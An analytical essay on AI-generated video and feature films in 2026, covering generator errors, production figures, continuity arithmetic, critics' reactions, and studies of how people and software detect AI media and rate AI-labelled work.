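The comparison DoNews published in November shows errors that still occur when the camera stays on the action. The reviewers judged a handful of clips by eye, so the results illustrate these errors but don't rank the models.

In a generated scene of an office fight, Seedance 2.5 made a cheek deform convincingly under a slap. Vidu Q4 Preview gave a pair of flying glasses an extra arm, and in Kling 4.0's version the clear lenses shattered into black fragments. Wan 3.0 turned the slap into a punch.

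None of the four models properly showed a woman winding spaghetti around a fork. Seedance and Wan turned the fork in pasta that was already coiled. Kling skipped the winding but made the rest of the movement look natural. In Vidu's clip, the loose strands were suddenly coiled once the fork left the plate.

The last test was a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls in which a ball striking one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. Kling did best, and Seedance's clip was broadly right but too slow. In Vidu's clip, two balls overlapped and the cradle flew apart after five seconds, while Wan's clip was wrong from the start.

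A production pipeline could correct the cradle's motion by calculating it in 3D software and having the generator add the look of steel and the lighting, as VOL-Agent does with its rough animations. Pasta and faces are much harder to simulate because they bend and stretch in many ways. For those shots, a film still depends on what the generator has learned from video.

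## What feature-length AI films show

An editor can cut away from a flaw in one shot, but a feature film also has hundreds of shots that have to match one another. In 2026 several teams finished features in which video generators made every image. One of these, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* calls it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI-generated feature. Making it took much more than a single prompt. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), about 31 people worked on it, the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, and actors performed all the voices.

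### Production figures

A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

| Film | Length | Clips generated | People | Time | Cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | feature | – | about 31 | a year | – | story, voices, music |
| *Hell Grind* | 95 min | 16,181 for the first 25 min | 15 | about two weeks, plus years on the script | under $500,000 | script, prompts, selection, editing |
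| *Steelay* | 90 min | 13,000 | – | six months | over 500 million won on AI use alone | direction, one performer's likeness |
| *Dreams of Violets* | 74 min | – | – | two months | under $2,000 | script, staging, voices, music, editing, colour |
| *Critterz* (2025 plan) | feature | – | about 30 | nine months | under $30 million | script, voices, artwork |
| *Nightborne* | 13 min | – | 32 licensed performers, plus crew | – | – | concept art, faces, voices, editing |
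| *Catacombs* | short | 3,229 | 1 | 242 hours | – | direction and selection |

*Hell Grind* is an action fantasy from Higgsfield, which runs a platform for AI video. The company gave its figures to Screen International, and Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that $400,000 of the budget went to computing. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* says the budget may be what a customer of the platform would have paid for the clips. Higgsfield showed the film at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival, though some headlines placed the premiere at the festival itself.

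The cost and schedule of *Dreams of Violets*, a drama about the January 2026 protests in Iran, come from a press release, Fountain 0's *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*. Its makers, Ash and Pooya Koosha, say in Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made* that only the visuals were fully AI-generated. Money Today (2026), a Korean business daily, reports the length, schedule and AI costs of *Steelay*, a science-fiction film. The clip count is less reliable because it comes from Cross (2026), *AI Filmmaking Delivers 90-Min Feature Without CG*, an article on a small news site that attributes the number to the film's makers.

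The table describes *Critterz*, an animated film backed by OpenAI, as its makers planned it in 2025. Cartoon Brew reported the budget and the nine-month schedule, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI-backed AI film 'Critterz' heads into production, targets Cannes premiere* gave the size of the team. According to The Ankler (2025), people would write, voice and draw, while OpenAI's tools would do much of the design and rendering. ETCentric's *OpenAI Making Its Film Debut with $30M Animation 'Critterz'* (2025) lists Sora among those tools. OpenAI announced Sora's closure two months before the planned May 2026 premiere.

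Experienced directors made the two shorts. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) describes how Kévin Mendiboure made *Catacombs* alone in 242 hours, averaging one generation every four and a half minutes. Neill Blomkamp, who directed *District 9*, made *Nightborne* with Seedance 2.0.

The films took very different amounts of labour. If all 31 people worked on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for the whole year, it took about 1,600 person-weeks, compared with 30 for the two weeks of *Hell Grind*. But the second figure seems low for the number of clips. If the whole 95-minute film needed as many generations per minute as its first 25 minutes, it would have taken about 61,000, or about 290 per person per day. Perhaps the team ran many at once and spent little time on each, or made some of the film before the two weeks began.

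### Fifty-four hours of clips for a 90-minute film

*Steelay*'s clips were about 15 seconds long. Together they would run for

13,000 × 15 s = 195,000 s ≈ 54 hours

which is about 36 times the length of the film. Most of them can't have reached the screen. If part of every clip had, each would have been visible for 0.4 seconds on average.

The number of clips the editors kept depends on how much they trimmed each one. If they used whole clips, they kept 360, or one in 36. But the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* average six seconds each. If the shots in *Steelay* were that length, the film would have 900 of them. Its editors would have kept one clip in 14 if every shot came from a different clip, or one in 29 if each clip supplied two shots.

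The ratio also can't show why people rejected the other clips. Some probably had warped hands, some just weren't as good as another take, and others may have belonged to scenes the director dropped. After finishing 30 minutes of *Dreams of Violets*, Ash Koosha went back and changed about 15 of them. Live-action films also discard a lot of footage. The editor of *Mad Max: Fury Road* had about 480 hours of footage for a two-hour film, or 240 times its length.

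*Hell Grind*'s team discarded a larger share of its footage than *Steelay*'s did. It generated 64 clips for each finished shot. At about 15 seconds each, the clips total 67 hours for 25 minutes of film, a ratio of about 160 to 1. *Steelay* was finished some months later, and its team credits better tools with making the film manageable. But the two films differ in subject and standards, so the difference between *Hell Grind*'s ratio of 160 and *Steelay*'s 36 is weak evidence that generators improved.

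The number of attempts per shot varied widely around the average of 64. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, compares scenes with several characters to a slot machine, and says that some shots took hundreds of attempts. If one shot in ten took 400, those shots would account for more than 60% of all attempts, and the others would have averaged about 27. Even one success in 27 attempts is far below the 90% success rate that the brokerage estimated for Seedance 2.0, probably because short dramas have lower standards.

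With one good take in 64, software used to review takes would approve about three bad ones for every good one if it wrongly passed just 5% of the bad takes. The people choosing the takes therefore did a large part of the work.

People also did much of the work before generating anything. The prompts for *Hell Grind* were often around 3,000 words long. At that length, one prompt for each of the 253 shots would total about 760,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*, although the team reused standard passages about cameras and lighting. Ted Chiang's complaint that a short prompt leaves most of the choices to the model hardly applies to a film made this way.

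### Why errors grow when clips are chained

A director could avoid matching separate shots by extending one clip again and again. The trouble is that each extension starts from the imperfect end of the last. Let d_k measure how far a character's face has moved from its original appearance after k clips. A simple model of drift is

d_(k+1) = a · d_k + e_k

where e_k is a new random error with standard deviation σ, and a is the share of the existing error that the next clip inherits.

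If a = 1, each clip copies the face from the previous clip, including its accumulated errors, and adds a new error. The errors partly cancel, so the typical drift after k clips is σ√k. If viewers notice a change of 5σ, typical drift reaches that level after 25 clips, or 12.5 minutes at 30 seconds each.

Drift can also cause more drift. Developers train generators mostly on real footage, so a generator continuing from a slightly waxy face gets unfamiliar input and may make the next face waxier. With a = 1.05, typical drift reaches 5σ after 13 clips, or six and a half minutes.

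A reference picture pulls the face back towards the original, which makes a smaller than 1. The typical drift then levels off at

σ / √(1 − a²)

With a = 0.8 this is about 1.7σ, however long the film is. The values of a are only illustrative, but they explain why all serious attempts at long films use references.

### What a reference picture leaves out

A front view of a character doesn't show the back of their jacket, so the generator has to fill it in each time the character turns around, and the result may differ between generations. More pictures help, but nobody can photograph every angle, expression and kind of light in advance. A still picture also doesn't show how the character walks or what they know at a given point in the story.

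A shot is much more likely to fail when it has several characters. Suppose a generator has an 80% chance of getting each character right, and the same chance for the position and interaction of each pair. A shot of one character works 80% of the time. A shot of four characters also has six pairs, so ten things must be right, and it works only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the time. This may be why the slot-machine behavior Mashrabov described appears in crowded scenes.

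Distant faces are another weak point. At the compression typical of open models, one patch covers 16 by 16 pixels. A face 800 pixels across in a close-up covers about 2,500 patches, while one 48 pixels across in a wide shot covers nine. Nine patches can hold very little of the detail that distinguishes one person from another, even when the generator has a perfect reference.

### Keeping the whole film in memory

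Generating a feature in a single pass would in principle avoid both problems, but by the formula given earlier it would take about 32,000 times as much computing as a 30-second clip. It would also require a lot of memory. A transformer that generates video in order typically stores two vectors per patch in every layer, so that new patches can draw on old ones without the model recomputing them. With 40 layers, vectors of 5,000 numbers and two bytes per number, each patch needs 0.8 megabytes. The 270 million patches of a 90-minute film would need 216 terabytes, the full memory of about 750 chips with 288 gigabytes each.

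A large AI company has that many chips, but tying them up for one film would be expensive. Engineers can compress the vectors or keep only the most recent ones. Keeping only the last 30 seconds would cut the total to 1.2 terabytes but would discard everything earlier. The makers of the 2026 features therefore made short shots from references and had people check that the shots matched.

### What critics noticed in the pictures and the acting

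Image quality drew the fewest complaints. Movieplayer.it's *Film e Intelligenza Artificiale*, published in September, says the era of melting faces and seven-fingered hands is over. The remaining faults are more noticeable where generated and filmed images appear together. The Korean studio CJ ENM combined live actors with AI in every scene of its feature *The House*. Son reports in Digital Today that filming took only four days, but that the backgrounds were inconsistent and the AI footage didn't match the resolution of the live action.

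Acting drew harsher criticism. TheWrap's review of *Dreams of Violets* described stiff movement, generic expressions and muddy dialogue that seemed disconnected from the picture. Ash Koosha had spoken much of that dialogue himself, and his voice was then altered with AI tools, so the lines were unconvincing even with a human performance behind them. Viewers of *Nightborne* complained of odd line readings and uncanny reactions, according to GamesRadar+'s *District 9 and Gran Turismo director has made a fully AI film*.

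Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, was kinder about the footage from *Hell Grind*, calling it the first AI work whose characters he found charming. But his new company has partnered with Higgsfield. The critic Graham Barlow saw the finished film in London. Hollywood can stop worrying "for now", according to the headline of his article, *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks* (Barlow, 2026).

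### Continuity and story

The Kooshas' second feature, *Odysseus: The Fall*, runs for 135 minutes. Movieplayer.it reports that faces change from shot to shot, especially in wide shots, as expected from the patch arithmetic. It also found missing eyeline matches, so characters don't seem to be looking at each other when the film cuts between them in conversation. In *Nightborne*, viewers spotted injuries that moved, actors who seemed to appear twice, and buildings that shifted in the background.

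Reviewers disliked the storytelling too. TheWrap found no clear narrative line in *Dreams of Violets*, and Movieplayer.it found the dialogue of *Odysseus* unconvincing. But people wrote these stories, and Movieplayer.it calls the script the most human part of *Odysseus*. The films are therefore poor evidence about whether AI can write or plan a feature.

Inexperience may also explain some of the faults. The Kooshas are first-time film-makers, and an experienced editor might have noticed the faulty eyelines. *Nightborne* is a better guide to the generator's limits because Blomkamp has directed several big-budget features. Viewers still found faults in its continuity and acting within 13 minutes.

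### Favourable reviews and a festival juror

Movieplayer.it praised *Nightborne* for its coherent world and clear directorial vision. It credited the human concept art and Blomkamp's control of pace and light. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *AI didn't ruin these films. It made them possible*, Thorbecke (2026) describes expecting slop at an AI film festival and being surprised by the films' humanity. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, presents Higgsfield's 110-minute crime film *The Cully Hill Boys* as a glimpse of cinema's future after watching only about ten minutes of it.

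Brian Welk of the trade publication IndieWire watched six hours of AI shorts as a juror for the Reply AI Film Festival in Venice. According to *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of his account, he found the same visual styles in unrelated films, heavy reliance on dreamlike imagery, and storytelling that lagged behind the technical novelty. The better films used the tools to serve a specific idea.

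Welk also suspected that dreamlike imagery was partly a way to avoid the generators' weaknesses, and the longer films fit that suspicion. Viewers can accept a face that changes in a dream or looks wrong in a horror film. According to Movieplayer.it, Blomkamp turned the uncanny look of AI people into a source of unease. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is an anthology (Cheng, 2026, *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*), so few characters have to look the same throughout. Frequent cuts, which TheWrap found distracting in *Dreams of Violets*, leave less time for the images to drift within a shot. A quiet family drama with four characters in one kitchen would be a much harder test.

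All these critics knew they were watching AI films, and none compared them blind with human-made ones. *Steelay*'s preview in Seoul came closer to a blind test, because Cross reports that the audience did not know beforehand how the film was made. But there appear to be no published results on how many people guessed that it was made with AI, and viewers who weren't told may not have considered the question.

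### The longest film from one prompt

None of the features comes close to the one-prompt version of the milestone. Even extended clips from Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5 last a few minutes at most, and a user usually directs the extensions.

The longest documented videos from automated pipelines appear to be A²RD's, which run up to ten minutes. A²RD beat rival methods on consistency in its developers' tests, but that is a much lower bar than telling a story that holds an audience's attention. Ajeya Cotra's harder prediction for the end of 2026 starts at ten minutes, and no published result shows a film of that length, made from one prompt, passing for a festival selection.

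### What has improved since 2025

Feature-length production has advanced quickly. In October 2025, The Korea Times (2025) described the 61-minute *Run to the West* as Korea's first feature to use AI throughout production, mainly for scenes that would otherwise need computer graphics. Less than a year later, the makers of *Steelay* described their 90-minute film as entirely AI-made. According to Creative Bloq, Coca-Cola couldn't keep the visuals consistent throughout an earlier 60-second Christmas advert.

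Faults within a single shot, such as deformed faces and extra fingers, have decreased the most. Consistency between shots has improved too, since nobody could have assembled a watchable feature from the generators of early 2025, but it still fails in wide shots and crowded scenes. Acting shows little sign of comparable progress. This comparison is only a rough guide because it rests on different critics watching different films, and it lags behind the technology. *Nightborne* used Seedance 2.0, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* took a year to make, so much of its footage probably predates the generators released this autumn.

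The three camps should expect different things from the next films. If scaling is enough, the number of takes per finished shot should fall with each larger generator, even in scenes with several characters. Higgsfield could test this by running the 253 *Hell Grind* prompts through newer models and having the same editors choose the takes. Advocates of pipelines should expect the hours of human work to fall faster than the number of takes, because software would reject more of the takes. People who think a new paradigm is necessary should expect single shots to keep improving while performances and long-range continuity stall.

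So far, continuity looks more tractable than acting. MAGI-2 kept a badge and a sticker the same across several changes of framing, and software can compare a face with a picture. No comparable check exists for whether an actor's grief is convincing. If acting is still stiff after another generation or two of larger models, the case for a new learning signal will be much stronger.

### Why a feasible film might not appear

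Studios may not want a one-prompt film even if they could make one. Cheng reports that they are adopting AI mainly for special effects and for work before and after the shoot. Russell's company plans to combine live actors with generated settings. Edward Saatchi, who produced *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, has been telling sceptical cinema owners that the film is human-made, with a human story and team. But in November the Academy ruled it ineligible for the animation Oscar, under rules that define animation as a human craft. A producer who advertised a film that no person had directed would have a harder time persuading both cinema owners and the Academy.

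If no such film exists in 2028, that would therefore be weaker evidence against the technology than it seems. But people outside the studios could make one too. *Dreams of Violets* cost its makers less than $2,000, not counting their own time, and a small company could have afforded *Steelay*'s bill for AI use. If software could turn one request into a good feature, hobbyists and AI developers would have good reason to demonstrate it. Studio caution could plausibly delay the first such film by months, but it would be a poor explanation for a delay of many years.

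## Whether expert judges will keep up, and whether origin matters in itself

By the time anyone makes a good feature film from one request, its judges will have had years to learn what AI films look like. Some viewers are already learning. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old who watched Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August. An animated segment looked "somehow both repetitive and different every time", and the viewer realised that it was AI-generated. Roth admitted that some scenes were. This is only an anecdote, and viewers who noticed nothing are unlikely to be reported. But it illustrates the view that judges get better at recognising AI work as it spreads, so a model that passes a test one year may fail the same test the next.

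### Five minutes of training on AI faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, show how little training it can take to get better at detecting AI-generated faces. They tested participants on 80 real faces and 80 made by StyleGAN3, an image generator of the type that preceded diffusion models. Some participants were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and the rest had ordinary ability. Separate groups took the test with and without a five-minute lesson. The lesson pointed out faults in six AI faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice answers.

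| Judges | d′ without lesson | d′ with lesson | Right on pairs without lesson | Right on pairs with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 | 42% | 48% |

Without the lesson, the super-recognisers' average d′ was so close to zero that StyleGAN3 would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25, but with the lesson the same generator would clearly have failed. Ordinary participants scored below chance without the lesson because the AI faces seemed more real to them than the real ones, and the lesson only raised them to chance.

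Super-recognisers' advantage doesn't automatically carry over to new models. In an earlier study, they beat chance on StyleGAN2 faces without training. They seem to have lost that advantage with the newer version, and training restored it. But Gray and colleagues acknowledge that their training works only if the faces contain visible faults. Its advice about a middle tooth may therefore be useless against today's diffusion models.

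### Readers who use chatbots every day

Experience with AI text seems to help much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave freelancers English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles, but also called about 52% of the human ones AI. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% and mislabelled only 4% of the human articles. Their d′ was about 3.2, compared with 0.1 for the other group.

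The frequent users then judged four more batches without feedback on their mistakes. The table shows the share of AI articles that they and two commercial detection programs caught. For the "disguised" articles, the researchers collected the readers' favourite clues in a guidebook and told the model to avoid them.

| Source of the AI articles | Majority of the five | Average of four readers | The fifth reader | Pangram | GPTZero |
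|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 95% | 17% | 100% | 77% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 100% | 93% | 0% | 90% | 47% |

OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, so none of the readers had seen its writing before. Four of them did as well as before. The fifth did much worse, because he or she had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. So a new model can sharply reduce an expert judge's accuracy or leave it intact, depending on which clues the judge relies on. o1-pro is now two years old, and these results don't show how the same readers would do with current models or with longer work, such as a novel.

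The five also used a variety of clues. One noticed that the invented people in AI articles were often called Emily or Sarah, and at least one of those names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another checked whether quotations sounded natural. A developer could quickly stop a model from overusing those names, but making quotations sound natural is harder.

### Judging together

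A majority vote helps when judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right with probability p, independently, the majority is right with probability

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The frequent users, including the reader whom o1-pro fooled, averaged about 91% accuracy over all 300 articles. With that average, the formula gives a majority-vote accuracy of 99.3%, or about two mistakes in 300. The actual majority made one mistake. For people like the inexperienced readers, who were right 52.5% of the time, the same vote would raise accuracy only to about 55%.

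Voting increases errors when judges share a mistake. If each person has a 55% chance of taking a particular real photograph for AI, a majority vote of 101 people will get it wrong about 84% of the time.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, found signs of this on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where people debate whether pictures and clips are real. Commenters give their reasons, and after 12 hours a bot turns the discussion into a score. On 285 posts where the submitter already knew the answer, the community was right 72% of the time. It caught 80% of the AI posts but called 33% of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. This figure isn't comparable with laboratory results because the study doesn't identify the generators and people tend to submit items they think will be difficult.

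Elmas also counted votes only from comments that gave an explicit reason. The votes were right on 45% of posts with three such comments, and nine of the 11 errors were real items that commenters called AI. They were right on 85% of posts with four or more, though there were only 27 of these posts.

The community has become more suspicious over time without clearly becoming more accurate. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI item rose by about 14% a month, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the overall trend wasn't significant either. This looks like a change in response bias, with no gain in sensitivity. A more favourable explanation is that the judges did learn, but only fast enough to keep up with better generators.

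Part of the community's skill would also be useless in a blind test, because finding the original photograph online settles the question without anyone having to see a difference. Only 4% of individual comments cited a search for the item's source, but 21% of the bot's summaries mentioned one.

### Which kind of expert?

The expert milestone refers to practitioners of the craft. A cinematographer knows how light falls on a face but may never have used a video generator, while someone who often makes AI clips may know Seedance's quirks well without knowing anything about lighting. The data on the freelancers don't distinguish between these two kinds of expertise, because the frequent AI users also wrote or edited regularly.

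The art tests from 2024 give a rough idea of the difference. Professional artists had a d′ of about 1.35, and 13 artists with experience of spotting AI images had about 1.9. Suppose that better generators shrink d′ at a rate g each year, and that judges' learning raises it at a rate l. The time until d′ falls to 0.25 is

t = ln(d′₀ / 0.25) / (g − l)

where d′₀ is the starting value. If better generators halve d′ every year, g is 0.69. Judges who get 20% better each year have an l of 0.18.

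| Judges | Judges learn nothing new | Judges improve by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional artists | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Artists experienced in spotting AI | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |

With these two invented rates, choosing judges who know AI output delays the milestone by six to eight months, and the judges' continued learning delays it by about a year. Under the formula, the milestone would never arrive if judges learned as fast as generators improved.

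That can't go on forever, though, because judges can only learn to see differences that exist, and those will shrink as AI work becomes more like human work. The two kinds of expert will probably merge as well, since many film-makers and writers now use these tools in their jobs. A test designer could avoid much of the ambiguity by giving craft experts an hour of labelled examples from the generator before the test. Passing would then be stronger evidence, and the result would be less likely to be out of date within a year.

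### Software as a stricter judge

Detection software can pick up statistical traces that no person would notice, and its developers can retrain it whenever a new generator appears. Among the 300 articles, Pangram caught 98% of those written by AI, more than any individual reader did, and wrongly flagged 2% of those written by humans.

Other programs were much less reliable. The open-source detector Binoculars caught every ordinary GPT-4o article but only 7% of the disguised o1-pro ones. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the readers' guidebook and used it as a detector, it caught all the ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 3% of the disguised ones, so a written list of clues didn't transfer the readers' skill. Pangram isn't always stricter than people either, since an earlier version missed nearly all of the fine-tuned literary passages described above. Picture detectors also get worse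 when generators change or when social media platforms compress the files, according to research that Elmas reviews.

If software were the judge, the date of the milestone would depend partly on developers' choices, such as whether to watermark their output. Google's invisible watermark identifies its videos however good they are, so a perfect film from Gemini Omni would still fail. Detection is useful to a streaming service that wants to label AI-generated uploads, as Deezer does according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are 'more wary than willing' to engage with AI*, but it doesn't show whether a film is as good as a professional's.

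### Chiang's argument about intention

Ted Chiang thinks even a work that fooled every judge would lack something. His familiar argument is that a short prompt leaves most of the choices to the model. His stronger argument is that choices at different scales work together. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with another of the same meaning and keep the book as entertaining. If he is right, someone who supplies only the plot has left out much of what makes the book entertaining.

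The artist Tim Boucher objects that painting and writing often don't feel like choosing, especially when they go well. But Chiang explicitly includes unconscious choices. It is harder to explain why a language model's selection of each word doesn't count as a choice too, since a model makes more than 10,000 selections when it writes a 10,000-word story.

Chiang answers that the model doesn't mean anything by the words it produces, and that language requires an intention to communicate. When a friend says "I'm sorry", the words are unoriginal, but they matter because the friend means them. The same words from a phone's auto-complete are worth nothing. Similarly, a novel is valuable partly because a particular person, with a particular life, chose to tell it. On this view, two novels with identical text could differ in value if a person wrote only one of them.

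Chiang makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that models fill in missing choices with bland or derivative ones. This is a claim about the text, so blind tests can count against it, and for short passages the fine-tuning experiment already counts against the charge of blandness. The second is that art needs someone who means it. No blind test could refute this, because it concerns the relationship between a maker and an audience, and in a blind test the audience isn't told who made the work.

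Chiang also accepts that some art could be made with AI. Someone who steered an image generator with tens of thousands of words over many sessions could deserve to be called an artist. In an interview with the Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, but pointed out that film differs from writing because budgets limit what filmmakers can make. A director could use AI to make an otherwise unaffordable film and still intend every scene.

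Critics reply that readers judge the work, not how it was made. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI poetry has been poor but disputes that the technology inherently rules out good art. The AI art test offers some support for judging the work alone. Chen and colleagues found that even many people who disliked AI art had an AI-made favourite that they believed was human work.

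The viewers evidently didn't need a human maker to enjoy the picture, but they may have needed to believe there was one. Chiang compares AI text to the spots on a butterfly's wings that birds mistake for a predator's eyes, and a defender could say that these viewers made the same kind of mistake. It's unclear whether they would still like the picture after learning where it came from.

### What a label changes

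Researchers can study whether origin matters in itself by showing people the same work under different labels. Raj, Berg and Seamans did this with creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, running 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). People gave lower ratings when they believed AI was involved, by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

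*Know Your Author* found no reliable penalty, but the two results are compatible. Its 254 participants each read one of two very short stories by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name and 4.52 with Claude's, a drop of about 4%. With roughly 80 people per label, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.44 points, so a true penalty of 6.2% is well within the range the data allow. Reliably detecting a penalty of that size would take about 370 people per label. The stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, another sign that these averages are noisy.

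The label had a much larger effect on how much work people thought the author had done. They typically estimated that the human-labelled stories took 148 minutes to write and the AI-labelled ones six. People who assumed more effort also enjoyed the stories more. This fits Chiang's claim that readers value effort, though people may also have assumed that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

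Other art forms show a similar pattern. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labelled as AI. Music Business Worldwide describes research from Stanford University and Reed College in which people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a human had composed it.

### What audiences say they want

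Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (July 2026), a summary of survey results, reports that more Americans said AI would put them off than attract them, and about a third were indifferent. People aged 55 and over were the most negative. Those aged 13 to 17 were positive on balance about every medium, but those aged 18 to 24 were far more hostile, and the two groups differed by 58 points on AI-scripted films and television.

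Attitudes to AI music worsened during 2025. Net interest, the share of people more interested because of AI minus the share less interested, fell from −13% in May to −20% in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). AI music was improving quickly at the time, so better quality evidently doesn't guarantee more interest.

These answers describe how people expect to feel when they know that AI was involved, but often they won't know. In YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), 41% of Americans thought they could spot an AI-generated character in a live-action film, 15% thought they couldn't, and 43% weren't sure. The poll didn't test whether they could.

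### Why labels can't settle the question of capability

A simple way to separate the two questions is to write a judge's rating as

R = q + b

where q is the rating the judge would give the work blind, and b is the effect of believing that AI made it. A label experiment uses the same work throughout, so q stays fixed and any difference in ratings comes from b. The expert milestone concerns q. Raj told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all". The penalty could be just as large for a masterpiece as for a bad story.

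Mixing up the two can reverse a result. Suppose judges rating blind would give a human film 70 out of 100 and an AI film 72. If a label lowers the AI film's rating by 6.2%, to about 67.5, the human film is rated higher. Someone who saw only the labelled ratings would wrongly conclude that the generator wasn't good enough yet.

Labels matter for milestones that depend on the public, such as a bestseller or a film that reaches number one on a streaming service. With a 6.2% penalty, a labelled AI work would need a blind rating about 6.6% higher than a competing human work's to receive the same rating once labelled. The penalty could shrink if today's 13-to-17-year-olds keep their attitudes as they get older, even if generators don't improve.
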